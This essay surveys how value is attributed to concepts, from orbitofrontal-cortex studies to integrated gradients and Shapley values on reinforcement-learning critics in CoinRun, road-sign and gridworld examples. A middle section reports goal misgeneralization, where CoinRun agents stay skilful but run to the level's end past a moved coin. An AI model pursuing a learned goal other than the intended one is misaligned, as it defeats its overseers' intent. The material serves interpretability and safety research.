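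The formula is also uncertain. An option's average payoff is its amount multiplied by its probability. But as with the airport, adding the logarithms of the two gives the same ranking, so a monkey that always preferred the option with the higher average payoff could be adding or multiplying.

The study may explain why earlier work on people and monkeys pointed to different brain regions. Animals are usually trained for months on the same options, while people in experiments often choose between new ones. Bongioanni writes that the Oxford team thinks different circuits may handle familiar and new choices. This fits the tea jelly result, where signs of construction faded with experience. If so, a finding about how an agent values a new plan may not apply to plans it has often considered.

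### Does the brain compute values at all?

These studies all rest on the assumption that there is a value in the brain to find. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute that the brain by default represents a value for each option on a common scale and then uses those values to choose. They don't deny that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex rises and falls with how much an animal likes an option.

They have two main arguments. First, choosing doesn't require values. An animal can learn directly what to do in a situation, without learning how good each option is, and people often rely on rules of thumb that compare options on one or two attributes. Second, value is correlated with many other things, including attention, arousal and the tendency to act, so a neuron that tracks any of these will seem to track value in most experiments.

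The question is difficult to settle from choices. Suppose a chocolate bar scores 8 for taste and 1 for health, and an apple scores 5 and 6. An agent that adds the scores gets 9 for the chocolate and 11 for the apple, and picks the apple. Another agent never computes a total for either snack. It notes that the chocolate is 3 points better on taste and the apple is 5 points better on health, and picks the apple because the second difference is larger. The two agents will agree on every such choice, because the sum of the differences always equals the difference of the sums. An observer could therefore accurately attribute the second agent's preferences to additive contributions from taste and health, even though that agent never had a total to divide.

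Recordings from single neurons can help show whether a brain region represents the values of separate attributes or their total. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) showed monkeys options whose attributes appeared as separate cues, and tracked where the monkeys looked. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected the value of the attribute the monkey was attending to, independently of the other attributes of the same option. Perkins and Rich concluded that this region compares attributes and doesn't compute a total. This is evidence against the view that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the value of whole options, but another region could still combine the attributes, and the brain might treat attributes differently when they belong to a single object such as an apple.

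The best reply to Hayden and Niv's second argument comes from experiments that change the value of something without changing the thing itself. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes one such experiment on macaques. A typical orbitofrontal neuron responded to the taste of glucose when the monkey was hungry, but its response fell to zero as the monkey drank its fill. The neuron kept responding to blackcurrant juice, which the monkey still wanted. A neuron that represented only taste would have kept responding to glucose, and one that tracked general arousal should have responded less to both drinks.

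The experiment doesn't fully answer the first argument, because a monkey that is full of glucose also becomes less inclined to drink it. The neuron might follow that inclination and not a value that produces it. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) provides some causal evidence on this point, concluding that the region helps to compare values and doesn't just reflect them.

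Another kind of evidence is whether preferences are *transitive*, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Choosing by values on a single scale guarantees this, but some rules of thumb don't. Suppose an agent picks the tastier of two snacks unless their taste scores are within 1 point, in which case it picks the healthier one. If A scores 3 for taste and 1 for health, B scores 2 and 2, and C scores 1 and 3, the agent prefers B to A and C to B, but also A to C.

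Earlier studies had suggested that people with ventromedial damage make circular choices like these. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) had such patients choose repeatedly among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' choices varied more between repetitions than other people's, but they were consistent with transitive preferences. If a single scale produces this order, that scale can't be held only in the damaged region. However, transitivity is weak evidence for a scale, because the agent that adds up differences is transitive too.

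Hayden and Niv are therefore right that a correlation with value is poor evidence that the brain stores a total, but nobody has shown that it works without one. For attribution, the dispute matters a great deal if an observer wants to find or change the score inside the agent. It matters less for predicting choices, since a formula can predict them whether or not the brain computes it.

### Weights that move with attention

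Part of the dispute may arise because researchers are looking for the value of an object, while in Byrnes's theory only thoughts have a valence. The theory would roughly predict a neuron whose activity changes whenever a monkey looks at a different attribute, but it still needs a mechanism that carries the result of one thought over to the next.

If attention sets the weights, there is no single way to divide an object's value among its attributes. Suppose the attribute a person is thinking about counts in full and the other is multiplied by 0.3. When the person thinks about taste, the chocolate is worth 8 + 0.3 = 8.3 and the apple 5 + 1.8 = 6.8, so they prefer the chocolate. When they think about health, the chocolate is worth 2.4 + 1 = 3.4 and the apple 1.5 + 6 = 7.5, so they prefer the apple. Taste accounts for 96 percent of the chocolate's value in the first case and 71 percent in the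 second. Averaging over the two cases would give weights that describe neither.

*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that food produces a stronger response in the human orbitofrontal cortex when people attend to its pleasantness than when they attend to its physical properties. Needs can have a similar but more specific effect. Drinking glucose reduced a monkey's liking for glucose but left its liking for blackcurrant juice almost unchanged, so the weights on different rewards can change separately.

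Ventromedial frontal damage can also change the weights without destroying the ability to judge. In *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, patients with this damage rated artworks consistently and made choices that matched their ratings, but their ratings agreed less closely with healthy people's than other patients' ratings did. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Alters how Specific Attributes are Weighed*, Vaidya, Sefranek and Fellows found that such damage changes how much particular attributes of an artwork contribute to its value. Checking only whether the patients' choices were consistent would not have revealed this change.

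People may not always judge a whole by summing its parts, even when each part has its own value. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, note that the best summary of a past experience would usually be the sum of its elements, but that people's judgments often imply an average. If so, adding a fairly good day to the end of a very good holiday can lower how good people remember it being, just as the sticker lowered the average valence of the thought about candy.

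Overexpectation is evidence against pure averaging, but the animals were predicting a reward, which is a very different task from looking back over a series of events, as the people were doing. A person may well add the courses' values when deciding what to order and average them when remembering the meal. An observer would need to know which the person was doing before taking a low remembered score as a sign that they disliked any one course.

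## CoinRun and gradient attribution in a critic

Neuroscientists infer a person's score for a dish from bids or blood flow, and can't be sure the brain contains a single score. A trained game-playing agent avoids both problems. Its critic is a neural network that outputs the score as a number, and a researcher can read and change every value inside it. Finding the concepts is the hard part, because the values inside the network aren't labeled.

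In 2020, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere published a detailed study of one such critic. The agent plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it has to get past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava to reach a coin, its only source of reward. The levels are randomly generated, but the coin is always at the right-hand end.

The agent learned to play over about two billion steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard *actor-critic* method. One network serves as both the critic and the actor, or *policy*, which chooses the actions. At each step the network receives a single 64 × 64 pixel image and outputs a probability for each action and the critic's score. The discount is 0.999 per step, so the score is the chance of completing the level, reduced slightly for the time it will take. If the agent were certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the score should be about 90 percent.

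### Slopes along the way

The researchers attributed the score to the activations in one hidden layer of the network. Let A(x) be the layer's activations for an image x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The simplest method, *gradient times activation*, multiplies each activation by the slope of F, which is how fast the score changes as that activation changes.

If F is a weighted sum, each slope is a weight, and the method returns Byrnes's formula of weight times activation. Otherwise the slope at the input may differ from the slope along the path to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the score is 1 and the slope is 0, so the method gives x no credit, even though x alone produced the score.

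The method can also give too much credit. The agent's plan has a score of 2T + P + 6TS. At the full plan, the slopes are 8 for T, 6 for S and 1 for P, the same as the ablation figures. They add up to 15, which is more than the plan's score of 9.

*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope over the whole journey. Applied to the hidden layer, the formula is

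attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ∇F is the list of slopes and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the activations grow together from zero to their actual levels. At each small step, the change in the score is the sum of each slope times the change in its activation. Adding up the steps therefore gives the total change, and the contributions sum to V(x) − F(0).

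In the example with the flat stretch, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by x = 2 gives the full score of 1. In the agent's plan, the task's slope is 2 + 6α, which averages 5, and the servers' slope is 6α, which averages 3. The overseer's share is 1. The three shares add up to 9 and match the Shapley values.

The CoinRun researchers approximated the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. For the agent's plan, this would give 5.3, 3.3 and 1, which add up to 9.6. The sum property therefore holds only roughly unless the steps are small. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 steps.

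Integrated gradients and Shapley's rule don't always agree. Suppose the score is the number of complete pairs of gloves, and the input is one left glove and three right gloves. On the straight path from zero, left gloves are always scarcer, so integrated gradients gives them all the credit. Shapley's rule gives each side half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss the same function as the minimum of two variables, consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

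### What the path assumes

Any path from the baseline to the input gives contributions that add up to the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, choose a different path. They point out that the straight line treats the inputs as independent, so integrated gradients can credit an effect while ignoring its cause.

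Suppose a critic responds only to the overseer's pleasure, and finishing the task pleases the overseer. Ordinary integrated gradients gives all the credit to the overseer, while a path that follows the causal chain passes some of it back to the task. The causal path is useful for finding out what drives the score in the world, but it can credit a concept the critic never uses, and the observer must already know the causal graph. Ordinary integrated gradients is the better choice for finding out what the critic responds to.

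Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero, but in the CoinRun network a layer of zeros scores about as much as an average screen. The contributions therefore explain why a screen scores above or below average, and the researchers call them good news and bad news. No real screen switches off the whole layer, so the activations near the start of the path are off-distribution. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) warns that a zero baseline can introduce artifacts when it lies far from the data. One way to avoid such inputs is to edit the game state and score it again, as Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) do in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*.

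Attributing the score to a hidden layer has another drawback. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Integrated gradients meets this requirement when it divides the score among pixels. But two such networks can have different hidden layers, so attributions to a hidden layer depend on how the network computes the score. The CoinRun researchers accepted this because a pixel is a poor candidate for a concept.

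### From attributions to object detectors

The layer they chose has 32 *channels*, each of which detects one visual pattern wherever it appears on the screen. Attribution produces a number for each channel at each position, far too many for a person to read.

To reduce them, the researchers computed attributions for a few thousand screens and put them in a table with a row for each position on each screen and a column for each channel. They applied *non-negative matrix factorization*, which approximates a large table as the product of two small ones without negative entries. One small table describes a handful of patterns, each a mix of channels. The other gives the strength of each pattern at each position. Because attributions can be negative, they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

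Most of the patterns were close to a single channel. The researchers labeled each one by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most strongly. With four patterns, they found one for coins, one for buzzsaws, one for enemies moving left, and one for anything moving right, including the agent. Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones. Factoring the activations themselves also gave recognizable patterns, but factoring the attributions better picked out the ones that affected the score.

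The method worked only because the training levels varied. Two of the researchers judged, on average, about 20 percent of the patterns interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with about 84 percent in agents trained on 100,000. The judgments were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were looking at, but the gap is large.

Other agents may not keep their concepts in separate channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent with a similar five-layer design that collects colored keys in a fixed order to reach a gem. Swapping one key for another, or for the gem, changed how active the channels were but not which ones were in use. Adding a constant to every activation in one layer switched the agent from going for the blue key first (93 percent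 of the time) to going for the green key first (94 percent). A sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating mixed concepts into distinct features, found the same shared code. Attributing a score to one of these channels would not attribute it to any particular object.

These results come from one game and mostly from one saved version of the network, and they concern the agent's choice of target, not its critic. They still show that we can't assume other networks will have detectors as neat as those in CoinRun.

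Comparing attribution maps between agents is harder still. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of agent on CoinRun and reports more diffuse attention in an agent that learns only action values than in agents with a curiosity reward. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the paper's two mapping methods, can give different attributions for networks with identical outputs, so some of the differences between the agents may come from the method. A diffuse map also doesn't show which objects the agent values.

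### Misread shapes and missing buzzsaws

The CoinRun study checked its detectors in two ways. The first was to search for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. Once, the critic's score jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the coin detector had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. Another time, the score dropped from 94 to 85 percent because the buzzsaw detector had responded to the agent, which was gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behavior.

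These cases are persuasive because the attributions explained errors that the researchers hadn't used to build the detectors. The cases are also anecdotes, so the researchers added a quantitative test. They edited the network's weights to stop later layers from receiving the buzzsaw pattern, and did the same in a separate copy for enemies moving left. Each version then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

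| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving pattern removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels and few others. Failures involving enemies moving right also rose in the third row, probably because enemies can turn around.

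The last row shows that the buzzsaw edit was incomplete. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by about 32 points, while removing the pattern raised them by about 12, or 39 percent as much. Repeating the procedure never raised that percentage beyond roughly 50 without damaging other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so the share of the score credited to the "buzzsaw" pattern may not be their whole contribution.

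The test also measures deaths rather than the critic's scores. The actor and the critic both use this layer, and the edit shows that the actor relies on the pattern to avoid buzzsaws. This confirms that the pattern detects buzzsaws, but not that buzzsaws affect the critic's score by the amount calculated with integrated gradients.

### Three percent for the coin, minus one for the wall

Some attributions had the wrong sign. On one screen, the buzzsaw detector contributed positively at one position and negatively at the position next to it. The researchers' best guess about the cause was *collinearity*, meaning that some features occur together so reliably that training can't separate their effects.

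They illustrate this with the end of the level, where the agent always sees both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the score should rise by 2 percent when the end comes into view. The critic could add 1 percent for each, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall. Both critics make the same predictions on every training level, so prediction error during training can't distinguish them.

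An observer using integrated gradients would report that walls slightly raise the first critic's value estimate and lower the second's. Both reports would be correct, because the critics differ. On a screen with a coin and no wall, which never occurs in training, one critic would raise its estimate by 1 percent and the other by 3 percent.

### Moving the coin

In 2021, a group formed at AI Safety Camp, a research program, tried such screens. They trained agents on levels with the coin at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agents dodged obstacles as well as before but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent from the 2020 study did the same. The group's final paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term *goal misgeneralization* for failures where an agent stays competent in a new setting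 but pursues the wrong goal.

The success rate alone can hide the failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that a standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with a moved coin. A simple program that moves and jumps to the right at random got the coin 55.50 percent of the time. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Armstrong and colleagues also saw the trained agent jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

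The critic seemed to ignore the coin too. When the 2021 group applied the attribution tools from the 2020 study to levels where the coin had been moved, the coin mostly lost its positive attribution. In one level, the critic's score rose far more when the end wall came into view than when the coin did.

Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic's average score for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The score was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This is stronger evidence than a single attribution because it tests the coin both with and without the wall in view. If the coin and the wall had merely been redundant, the coin would still have raised the score when the wall was out of view. However, an average could hide cases in which the coin raises the score and others in which it lowers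 it.

The attribution maps from Langosco and colleagues add less. They highlight the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they use the plain gradient at the input, which is zero wherever the score has flattened out. Langosco and colleagues also found the signs hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to be good, so they used only the magnitudes.

Collinearity may be fixed by breaking the correlation during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. A critic that adds 2 points for the wall and nothing for the coin makes no errors on ordinary levels. In the rare levels where the coin and the wall are in different places, its estimate is too low at the coin and too high at the wall. However rare these levels are, the errors keep raising the coin's weight and lowering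 the wall's until the critic credits only the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues resolved the ambiguity without new rewards. Their proprietary method uses unlabeled screens from the new levels to generate two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. A person then picks between two images, each showing success at one of the goals. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 65.42 percent for an agent that pursued the average of the two goals.

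### Why the attribution test is hard to read

A researcher on the 2020 study agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the 2021 group's attributions.

- The agent from the 2020 study had learned on the original version of CoinRun, which paints the agent's speed into the corner of the screen as gray squares. The moved-coin levels came from a later version without the squares. They were therefore more unfamiliar to that agent than the group had realized.
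- The group used the moved-coin levels both to find the patterns and to compute the attributions. The coin pattern might still contribute to the score, but too weakly for the factorization to select it. Finding the patterns on ordinary levels and then computing their attributions on the new ones would test this.
- A pattern's attribution can fall because the pattern is less active or because the score is less sensitive to it. The commenter expected a mixture of both.
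- Labels that come from the strongest examples can mislead. In the 2020 study, one pattern's strongest examples all contained buzzsaws, although the pattern often responded to platforms with no buzzsaws on them.

The third problem is the most important for deciding what the agent wants. Suppose the coin pattern has an activation of 3 and an average slope of 1 percent, so it contributes 3 percent. Its contribution will fall to 1 percent if either the activation drops to 1 or the slope drops to a third of a percent. In the first case, the network has trouble recognizing a coin in an unusual place, which is a change in what Byrnes calls the activation a. In the second, it recognizes the coin but gives it little value, which is a change in the weight w.

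The 2022 paper's comparison of average scores doesn't depend on finding patterns, so it avoids most of these problems. But it also can't separate recognition from value, because a coin the network doesn't recognize and a coin it doesn't value both leave the score unchanged.

### Trading credit between color and shape

CoinRun shows one pair of correlated concepts. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the problem systematically, with over 100 training histories. Its agents learned to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and some then learned to reach a different one. The goal's color and shape always occurred together, so nothing within one stage of training determined which should get the credit.

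Brown and Young then let each agent choose between objects in 276 pairings, most of which it had never seen. They fitted one score per object to the choices, and the scores predicted which object an agent would favor in about 90 percent of the pairings held back from the fit. They took the value of "red" to be the average score of all the red objects. Such an average can include the value of the concepts it appears with, as happened with the overseer in the agent's plan. Here every color appeared with every shape, so the comparison between colors is fair.

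Shape usually got more credit than color, but Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a similar test. Their agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

When an agent's second goal shared a feature with its first, the shared feature gained value and the new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. This resembles blocking in animals, and Brown and Young based their explanation partly on the Rescorla–Wagner model. They propose that each stage of training changes the values roughly as little as the new goal requires, so a feature that already has value leaves less for the new feature to gain.

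The order of training can therefore have a lasting effect that isn't apparent from the final task. These values come from the agents' choices, not from their critics, which can assign different values.

### An actor that runs past its critic's favorite place

Langosco and colleagues tested for such a difference by building levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's score peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent that sought high scores would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached a wall, it went through and kept going right, because the actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

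PPO makes this gap possible. During training, it compares how an action turned out with the critic's forecast, and makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than forecast. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic. On the training levels, moving right always led to the wall and the coin, where the level ended, so no error revealed that the actor and critic had learned different things.

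In Byrnes's theory, by contrast, a thought's valence decides whether it leads to action, so dividing the valence among concepts should help explain what the agent does. An observer using a correct division of the critic's score would predict that an agent like the one in CoinRun stops at the wall. To predict the agent's next move, the observer can instead apply integrated gradients to the actor's output for "right", since the method works on any output of the network.

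## Road signs, gridworlds and Shapley values for value estimates

An agent like the one in CoinRun produces many numbers, and an observer has to decide which one to divide before choosing a method. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) complained that earlier researchers had skipped this step. Those researchers had applied SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values, to an agent's policy or to its value function without working out what the resulting shares meant. In an extended version from 2025, Beechey and colleagues separate three things an observer might want to explain: what the agent does, how well it does, and how well someone predicts it will do.

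### Three games at a road junction

For each of the three, they define a game in Shapley's sense. The players are the *features* of the agent's situation, such as the speed of a car or the text on a road sign. The games differ in the number they attach to a set C of features:

- The behavior game uses the probability that the agent takes a particular action when it knows only the features in C.
- The outcome game uses the reward the agent collects, on average, from this situation onward. The agent must act on C alone whenever it is in this situation, but it sees everything elsewhere.
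- The prediction game uses the best forecast of that reward that anyone could make from C alone. The agent itself still sees everything.

In each game, Shapley's rule divides the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none.

The main example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and gives 10 miles, which the paper writes as (R, 10). At the second it points left and gives 2 miles, or (L, 2). Each move costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. Both turns at the first junction lead to routes of the same length, but a right turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip. The car can therefore expect 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second, or −1 if it turns right at the second.

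Beechey and colleagues compare two cars, agents A and B, that both obey a complete sign. Agent A uses only the direction and turns at random if it can't see the direction. Agent B has also learned that 10 miles means right and 2 miles means left, so it turns at random only if it can see neither the direction nor the distance. A random turn at the second junction earns 9 or −1, which averages 4.

| Features known at (L, 2) | Return for agent A | Return for agent B |
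| --- | --- | --- |
| both | 9 | 9 |
| direction only | 9 | 9 |
| distance only | 4 | 9 |
| neither | 4 | 4 |

For agent A, the direction adds 5 points whether or not the distance is already known, and the distance never adds anything. The direction therefore gets all 5 points. For agent B, whichever feature comes first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 2.5.

The three games can give very different answers about the same car. These are agent B's shares, which are equal for direction and distance in every case:

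| Game | Share of each feature at (R, 10) | Share of each feature at (L, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior (probability of the turn it takes) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the reward, because both turns are equally good. Its prediction shares are negative because the expected return at this junction is 8, below the average of 8.5 for the two junctions.

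### Unknown features and impossible inputs

Agents A and B respond identically to every complete sign, so whether the credit is split 5 and 0 or 2.5 each depends entirely on what we assume the car does with half a sign. A trained policy has no defined response to half a sign, so researchers usually fill in the missing features with values from other situations and average the results. They do this in two ways.

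The *conditional* method averages over the situations the agent actually meets in which the known features have their present values. The *marginal*, or interventional, method keeps the known features fixed and draws the others from all the values they take in any situation, even if the combination makes no sense.

Suppose a critic has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, but ignores x₂ and outputs x₁ as its score. In the agent's world, x₂ always equals x₁, and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. The table shows the average scores and the resulting shares when both inputs are 1.

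| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of x₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Share of x₂** | 0.25 | 0 |

The methods give different values in the row where only x₂ is known. In the agent's world, x₂ = 1 guarantees that x₁ = 1, so the conditional average is 1. The marginal method pairs x₂ = 1 with x₁ = 0 half the time. It correctly shows that the critic ignores x₂, but only by evaluating the critic on an input that never occurs.

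The two cars differ in the same way. If a network reads only the direction on the sign, the marginal method describes it as agent A and the conditional method describes it as agent B.

Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional method, arguing that a policy's response to an impossible input has no clear meaning. They also doubt that the marginal method's zeros matter much in practice, because neural networks tend to use every feature a little. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum instead recommend the marginal method for almost all purposes, because the conditional one mixes up association and causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional method for risk management, because the marginal one can give strongly correlated features implausibly large shares.

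The conditional method needs an estimate of which values go together, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that any errors in that estimate carry over to the shares. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal method. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every missing feature separately and so creates even more impossible inputs, though an explanation that analysts find clear can still be misleading.

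The marginal method is clearly better for finding out what a critic values. Of the two CoinRun critics, one scores the coin and the wall at 1 each, and the other scores the coin at 3 and the wall at −1. If the coin and the wall appear together on half of all screens and never separately, both critics give those screens a score of 2, which is 1 point above average. The conditional method gives the coin and the wall 0.5 each for both critics, because it uses only screens that occur, and the critics agree on all of them. The marginal method gives 0.5 each for the first critic, but 1.5 for the coin and −0.5 for the wall for the second.

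For any weighted sum, a feature's marginal share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. An observer who used this method on a critic like the one Byrnes describes could therefore recover the weights. However, the shares depend on scores that no prediction error ever corrected. That is a good reason to avoid the shares when explaining the agent in familiar situations, but those scores are needed to predict what the agent will do when a coin appears without a wall.

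The conditional method also makes it hard to generalize across situations. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behavior shares average to zero over the situations the agent meets, and that its prediction shares do too. The −0.25 and 0.25 at the two junctions are an example. An observer therefore can't learn what a critic values overall by averaging behavior or prediction shares, although averages of outcome shares can differ from zero.

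For the same reason, behavior shares reveal little about an agent that always acts the same way. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) computed shares for several agents that play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. One agent only ever took a single action, and its shares were close to zero. This is correct, because the shares explain departures from the agent's average behavior and this agent had none.

### Do value shares reveal what an agent will do?

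In 2023, Beechey and colleagues claimed that Shapley values of a value function are unrelated to an agent's performance or behavior, and gave two main examples.

The first is a small gridworld in which the best move is always north. Going north is worth 8 points from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones, so the average is 8.5. In a lower square, the vertical coordinate gets a share of −0.5 and the horizontal coordinate gets 0. But the agent would go north and earn 8 whatever it knew about its position, so knowing either coordinate doesn't affect its behavior or return.

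In the second example, an agent plays tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the value function is 0 everywhere and no square gets any credit, even in a position where the agent will lose unless it blocks the opponent's line. In that position, the outcome game gives the largest shares to the opponent's two marks, as one would expect.

They argue that hiding a feature from the value function changes the forecast but not the policy, so the shares can't show how the feature affects the agent's actions. This is right for an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose actor ignores the critic after training. It is much less convincing for an agent such as a deep Q-network (DQN), which scores every available action and takes the highest-scoring one. Byrnes's theory describes people as choosing in roughly this way.

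Such an agent's choice depends on the gap between its options' scores. In the gridworld, a sideways move wastes a step, so it scores 1 point less than north from every square. Because this gap is constant, neither coordinate gets a share of it. The −0.5 was part of both actions' scores, so it cancels out. In the tic-tac-toe position, the blocking move scores 0 and every other move scores −1, so the gap is 1. In some other positions, several moves lead to a draw and there is no gap between them. The shares must add up to the difference between the gap of 1 and the average gap, so they can't all be zero. Both examples fail to explain the agent because they divide one option's score and leave out the alternatives.

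The road signs give a similar result for a third car that scores both turns and takes the better one. If it can't see the whole sign, it averages each turn's scores over the junctions that fit what it can see. Left and right both score 8 at the first junction, while left scores 9 and right scores −1 at the second. With no sign, the car gives left an average of 8.5 and right an average of 3.5, so it turns left. At the second junction it therefore earns 9 with or without the sign, so both features have an outcome share of 0, whereas the sign was worth 5 points to the cars that guessed at random.

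Left leads right by 10 points at the second junction, 0 at the first, and 5 on average. Direction and distance each get half of the 5 points above average. These shares explain why the car prefers left more strongly than usual at the second junction, but not why it turns left, since it would turn left without them. A share of the gap affects behavior only if removing it would put another option ahead.

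The connection is more direct for an agent that scores plans. In the road-sign example, an absent feature is something the car doesn't know, but in a plan it is an ingredient the plan doesn't contain. Removing the servers cuts the score of the agent's plan from 9 to 3, so if the agent also has a plan worth 5, it would choose that one instead. But if every available plan pleased the overseer, that concept would add 1 point to each plan and not affect the choice.

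The 2025 paper gives further evidence against the claim about behavior, using a game with two dice in which the player may re-roll either die, both or neither. After each decision the game ends with probability one half, and it pays 1 if the total is at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. With a 3 and a 6 on the table, the 3 has a prediction share of −0.22 and the 6 has 0.23. In every state of the game, a die's share is negative exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

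This works because the player can replace each die separately, so a die that lowers the forecast is worth replacing. The rule doesn't hold in general. In the gridworld, it would correctly predict that the agent leaves the lower row, where the vertical coordinate has a negative share, but the agent also leaves the upper row, where the share is +0.5.

The claim about performance holds up better. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the secret code is two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. If no letter had been right, the agent would have known the code was BB. The clue gets a large negative prediction share because it is bad news compared with that alternative. But it gets a large positive outcome share because the agent would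 guess worse without it. Someone looking only at the value function might conclude that the agent would do better to ignore the clue.

Outcome shares are easy to misread too, since people can evidently find a sensible explanation for the wrong numbers. The 2023 paper reported that a taxi's vertical coordinate contributed much more to its performance than its horizontal one, and explained that a taxi that didn't know its vertical position might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. The 2025 paper corrects the result, as the two shares had accidentally been swapped. It says the original discussion wasn't entirely wrong but considered only some combinations of features.

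The distinction between the games has been slow to spread. Qian and colleagues say the 2023 and 2025 papers apply SHAP to the outputs of value functions, a practice those papers criticize.

### Why this action and not that one?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed counterfactual Shapley values, which divide the difference in score between the best action and one alternative, or the average difference between the best action and all the others.

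One of their tests is a gridworld in which the best move is always to the right. In the starting corner, the row contributes 3.2 points to the score for moving right and the column contributes 7.8. For moving up, they contribute 3.2 and 5.8. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0 for the row and 2 for the column, although the row appears to matter a good deal to each score alone. This makes sense because moving right changes only the column. Over all nine squares, the column's average share of the gap was between 2.1 and 3.7, and the row's was between −0.8 and 0.4.

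The results for a taxi game are harder to interpret. When the taxi has reached a waiting passenger, the passenger's location is the only feature with a positive average share, which is plausible. But the four shares add up to about −1.1. If the score with no features is 0, as the paper's definitions suggest, the total should equal the best action's advantage over the others, which can't be negative.

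Shi and colleagues also handle missing features differently, by training a separate network on each set of features. The shares therefore describe a family of agents that learned with less information and may have different preferences from the agent under study. Beechey and colleagues rejected this approach because retraining solves a new problem, may not converge, and may produce a policy unlike the original, especially if the original was not optimal.

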